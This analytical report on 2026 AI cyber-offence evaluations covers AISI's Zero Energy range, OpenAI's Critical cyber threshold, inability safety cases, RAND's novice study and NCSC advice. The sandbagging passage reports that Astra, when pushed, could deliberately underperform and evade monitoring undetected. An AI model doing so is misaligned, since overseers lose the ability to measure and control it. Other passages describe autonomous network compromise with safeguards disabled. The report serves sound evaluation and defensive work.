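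AISI told the agents only this goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't search for help or a leaked solution.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
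| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row show that a model is reliable, but not that it never fails, since a model that solved the range only 80% of the time would still complete twelve runs in a row about 7% of the time.

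GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, although The Decoder had reported that it did best on The Last Ones. Skill at following a planted route evidently didn't guarantee success. But Zero Energy has different defences from The Last Ones as well as no planted route, so the defences alone might have stopped the model. AISI could separate the two explanations by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on a hardened network with a planted route.

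AISI writes in its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, that the two newer models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned across systems. They also built tools or repaired existing ones, and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and Rodriguez and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in early 2025. An agent that tests a stated hypothesis has a reason to stop when the test fails, unlike an agent that merely varies a command.

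### Conditions that favoured the agents

AISI had intended the agents to break in from outside, but a router configuration mistake let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach the protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. AISI calls this an unintended position of "assumed compromise", and plans to fix the mistake and test future models from both outside and inside.

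The 23 successes are therefore not evidence that either model could have got in from outside. But the router was a weakness that nobody had planted, and Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed it. An agent that noticed and used it had found part of an unplanted route, though disguising the origin of a connection is an old technique. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, the router mistake alone did not make the range easy.

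The range lacked some protections. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The machines' security updates also dated from before September 2026, so a flaw made public in September or October could still have been open when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody would have planted a route through such a flaw, but the flaw itself would already have been public. These gaps may also help reconcile the result with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not breach fully hardened targets, since Zero Energy was hardened, but not fully.

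The lack of human or AI defenders matters more for judging strategy. An agent that learns by experiment fails many times, and fifteen hours of failed attempts on a monitored network would give defenders many chances to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

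AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. This was the right choice for measuring strategy, because refusals would have hidden the models' strategic ability.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, which AISI considers unusual today. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in real organisations. An agent can search a small network more thoroughly than a large one. But attackers find many of their openings through users and forgotten systems, and Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, so it is unclear whether a real company's network would have been easier or harder overall.

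AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. They are a reasonable minimum for what the models can do under the same conditions, but the starting position still gave the models an advantage. An evaluator would have to repeat the test with the router fixed to learn how large that advantage was.

### How original were the routes?

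On Zero Energy, the models reached at least the second grade of novelty. They combined findings from several systems into a route that the designers hadn't laid out and that, if Diario TI's account is right, the reviewers hadn't seen.

The description of their behaviour doesn't settle whether they went further. Help Net Security writes that the agents devised new techniques, but the AISI quotes it includes support a narrower claim, that the agents behaved in ways AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Human security researchers routinely form hypotheses and build tools, and they can end up with a known technique, a new flaw or a new technique. To establish the third grade, an evaluator has to identify a flaw that nobody had reported. The fourth is much harder to establish, because experts in the field have to confirm that nobody had described the method before.

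The answer depends on which routes the 23 successful runs took, not on how many runs succeeded. Five different routes would be much stronger evidence of range than a single weakness used in all 23 runs, which would show only that the models can reliably rediscover it. Comparing the routes would also show whether the models' openings still match as closely as those that Pasquini and colleagues saw in 2024.

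FrontierCyber is clearer evidence for the third grade, because Irregular identified the flaws and found that they were new. None of its three published cases reaches the fourth. AISI's account is better evidence of sustained planning, since a run on Zero Energy required linking many discoveries over several hours or days. Together they show that models can do more than reuse known attacks on known flaws, but they don't yet show a model inventing a kind of attack that people hadn't thought of.

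### Are the agents still looping?

A model can loop and still get a perfect score. Help Net Security's account of Zero Energy reports median time, tokens and cost, but not how often models repeated attempts or abandoned hypotheses.

Token use varied enough between runs that much of the effort in the slower ones may have been wasted. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, its fastest run, which cost $50, used about 22 million. The median run therefore used more than three times as many tokens to reach the same goal. The extra tokens may have gone to sensible hypotheses that turned out to be wrong, a longer route, or repeated attempts at an approach after the evidence suggested it wouldn't work.

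Suppose one agent tests thirty hypotheses for half an hour each, and the last one works. Another tests three, spends thirteen hours adjusting a fourth that can't work, then tries a fifth that does. Both take about fifteen hours and count as successes, but the second spent most of its run in a loop. It would probably have failed on a range with defenders or with a ten-hour limit.

Looping is harder to recognise in a trace because the agents built their own tools. A programmer repairing a tool runs it, changes a line and runs it again, perhaps fifty times. A program that counts similar commands would flag this as a loop, even if each change fixed one error and the next run revealed another. To tell debugging from looping, a reader could note when a result first contradicted a hypothesis and how many more commands the agent spent on that hypothesis.

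If these two models still loop, that no longer stops them from solving this range when they have enough time and nobody interrupts them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs may be more useful to read, because they could show whether the older model kept retrying one approach, or kept trying new ones but lacked knowledge that its successors had.

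## What does the limit mean for risk thresholds and defenders?

A model that can only run standard attacks is less of a danger to well-defended organisations, so a developer might release it with lighter safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, partly reflects this idea. The policy sets levels for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

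- It can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The second condition describes nearly the opposite of what Google DeepMind's team saw in March 2025, when a model defaulted to generic strategies. Such a model would not meet that condition but could still reach Critical through the first one, for example by examining every program in the same order and finding new flaws in many of them. A limit on strategy alone would therefore not keep a model below the threshold.

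The DeepMind team's test was whether a model makes attacks much cheaper, so a model can be dangerous by that test without coming up with any new ideas.

### Which condition did Astra meet?

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026 but didn't say which condition the model had met. Its explanation closely follows the first condition. OpenAI wrote that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human directing each move. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, repeats this explanation almost word for word.

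Most of the published evidence also concerns finding and exploiting flaws. The rebuilt version of ExploitBench uses 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts. On this test, Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also combined flaws to escape a hardened browser's sandbox and to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

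This is strong evidence that Astra can discover flaws, but weaker evidence that it meets the condition exactly as worded. The condition rules out human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts guided the model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if the teams used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". In Irregular's published browser case, the sandbox was off, whereas OpenAI reports an attack that escaped a sandbox.

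In December, both Astra models solved Zero Energy, which provided evidence for the second condition. Constantin reports that AISI believes its results support the Critical rating for both models. The agents received only a high-level goal and worked without help. But the router mistake let them skip the break-in from outside, so the runs weren't fully end-to-end.

It is also unclear what "novel" means in the condition. If a new combination of known techniques counts, the Zero Energy runs probably qualify. If the strategy must include a technique that nobody has used before, no published result meets the condition. OpenAI could leave this open because Astra needed to meet only one condition. The ambiguity would matter for a model that plans well but can't find new flaws.

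### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Developers can also argue that a model is safe because its strategic reasoning is limited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version for AI based on an "inability argument", that is, an argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

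Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked out this argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A developer first describes how the model might cause harm, for instance by helping a criminal group take over a company's network. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for that harm, such as a cyber range, and sets the test conditions. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm. The template breaks the main claim into smaller ones so that a critic can see which ones the evidence supports.

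A model's failure under one set of test conditions doesn't show that it lacks the capability. A different scaffold can change the result. With Incalmo, models went from almost no success on large networks to full control of several. A larger budget can also change the result. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit, so a failure at that limit is weak evidence about what an attacker with more money could do.

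A test with few runs can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds in 1% of its runs will fail all ten runs of a test about 90% of the time, since 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with the same model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 such attempts would cost $4,600. Repeated attempts would be riskier for the attacker on a defended network, but a developer who counts on that is relying on the defences as well as on the model's inability.

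Even a sound inability argument can also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and its two successors solved it, yet all three models came out between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document maintained from the start of a system's development until its retirement. For AI, that would mean repeating the tests whenever a better scaffold appears, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem, because they can't withdraw a model if someone else's scaffold later proves the inability argument wrong.

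A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI mostly saw evasion when it instructed the model to evade, so this isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests, but reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to rule that out.

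Inability arguments still have some value despite these problems. An agent that fails with several good scaffolds, a generous budget and expert help is probably a poor tool for most attackers. But the claim that a model tends to use generic tactics is much weaker than the claim that it can't do the harmful task, because some harmful tasks need only generic tactics.

For Astra, OpenAI now accepts that the model could cause severe harm and argues that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, instead of arguing that the model lacks the ability.

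### Standard attacks on weak targets

Suppose a standard attack works on one organisation in 200. An agent that tries it on 10,000 organisations will get into about 50. Repeating the attack on new organisations after it fails isn't looping, because a failure at one organisation is little evidence about the next. The same agent would have a very poor chance against one particular well-defended company. An agent's lack of originality therefore protects people less from attackers who will take any target than from those who want a specific one.

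Real incidents suggest that attackers often get in by familiar routes. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organisations already had’* reports, from the NCSC's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service. These categories are broad, and an attack on a public-facing application could use a zero-day, so the figure doesn't mean that 88% of attacks were generic. It also covers only how the incidents began.

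More direct evidence about attackers who use AI comes from the NCSC, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks exploited weaknesses that weren't new, and the tools didn't give attackers abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, and some still compromised systems or interrupted services. Persistence is useful to an attacker working through thousands of login pages, even though it is a fault in an agent stuck on one.

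### RAND's test of what novices could do

RAND's June 2026 study looks at how much skill an attacker still needs. In an earlier experiment, RAND gave novices and more technical users, some with a security background, up to eight hours for CTF challenges. The leading chatbots of August 2025 helped them only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

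The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They used plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND concludes that attacks non-experts could not carry out in 2025 are now possible for anyone who can install Claude Code.

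The agent test had no novice participants. The researchers typed the prompts themselves, and RAND infers that a novice could have done the same. That is plausible, given how little the prompts contained, though a novice might not recognise a stalled process. The agents in the comparison also had both newer models and the ability to run commands themselves, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

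One model also saved time and money by building on progress another model had left behind on the target. RAND treats this as a warning about real systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an attack. At least one attack therefore didn't start from scratch, so the times and costs may be slightly too low.

The agents faced only solvable challenges with no defender. The prompts supplied no strategy, so the agents had to find their own, but a standard one may often have been enough. The study supports fairly well RAND's limited claim that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. It is poor evidence about hardened targets or alert defenders, and RAND notes that testing only attacks leaves out how much AI helps the defence.

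### Barriers outside the test

An attacker using a commercial model first has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps rewording a request may eventually succeed, but a long attack needs many useful answers. OpenAI also monitors for misuse, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections.

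Company safeguards don't protect against open-weight models, which will probably have abilities like Astra's during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, and Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's estimate that open-weight releases trail the leading models by four to six months, which would put the date between January and March. AISI found a lag of almost seven months for GLM-5.2 on long attacks, which would move the date to about April.

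The attacker must also get into the network and avoid or outpace the people watching it. AISI names both as remaining barriers in a statement that Mathur quotes. Irregular's evasion score hardly rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which is some reason to think that detection still works. An agent that loops is also easier to notice, but only if the organisation checks its logs.

### What the NCSC advises

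The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the same day that AISI published its results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. According to KBY Technologies, the agency especially means networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC also expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

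It advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, because they may have accepted risks that took too much skill or time to exploit. Suppose a company kept an old server online in 2025 because breaking in would take $10,000 of expert labour and the data was worth $3,000 to a thief. If an attempt now costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and one in ten succeeds, a break-in costs $1,680 on average. That is less than the data is worth, so the company's reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. Apart from the $168, these numbers are invented, and the $168 comes from a test with safeguards off and no defenders.

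Some of the NCSC measures that Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security list don't depend on how original the attacker is, so they would still work if models stopped relying on familiar methods. The NCSC itself doesn't make this distinction.

| Measure | Against a familiar attack | Against a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need it | Removes the opening | Removes the opening |
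| Fix known flaws within hours, not days | Closes the flaw | Little help until someone reports the flaw |
| Use passkeys and protect administrator accounts | Blocks many stolen or guessed passwords | Can limit how far the attacker gets |
| Monitor continuously and be ready to isolate systems | Can catch repeated attempts | Can catch what the attacker does after getting in |
| Keep tested backups and rehearse the response | Speeds recovery | Speeds recovery |

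The agency also tells organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that an attacker may already be inside. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but writes that organisations now need to follow it more urgently.

Defenders can use AI agents too, but not as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking the systems they protect. The NCSC suggests starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means having the agent advise a person instead of changing a system itself. This precaution is sensible, but a person must then approve each fix, which makes it harder to patch within hours.
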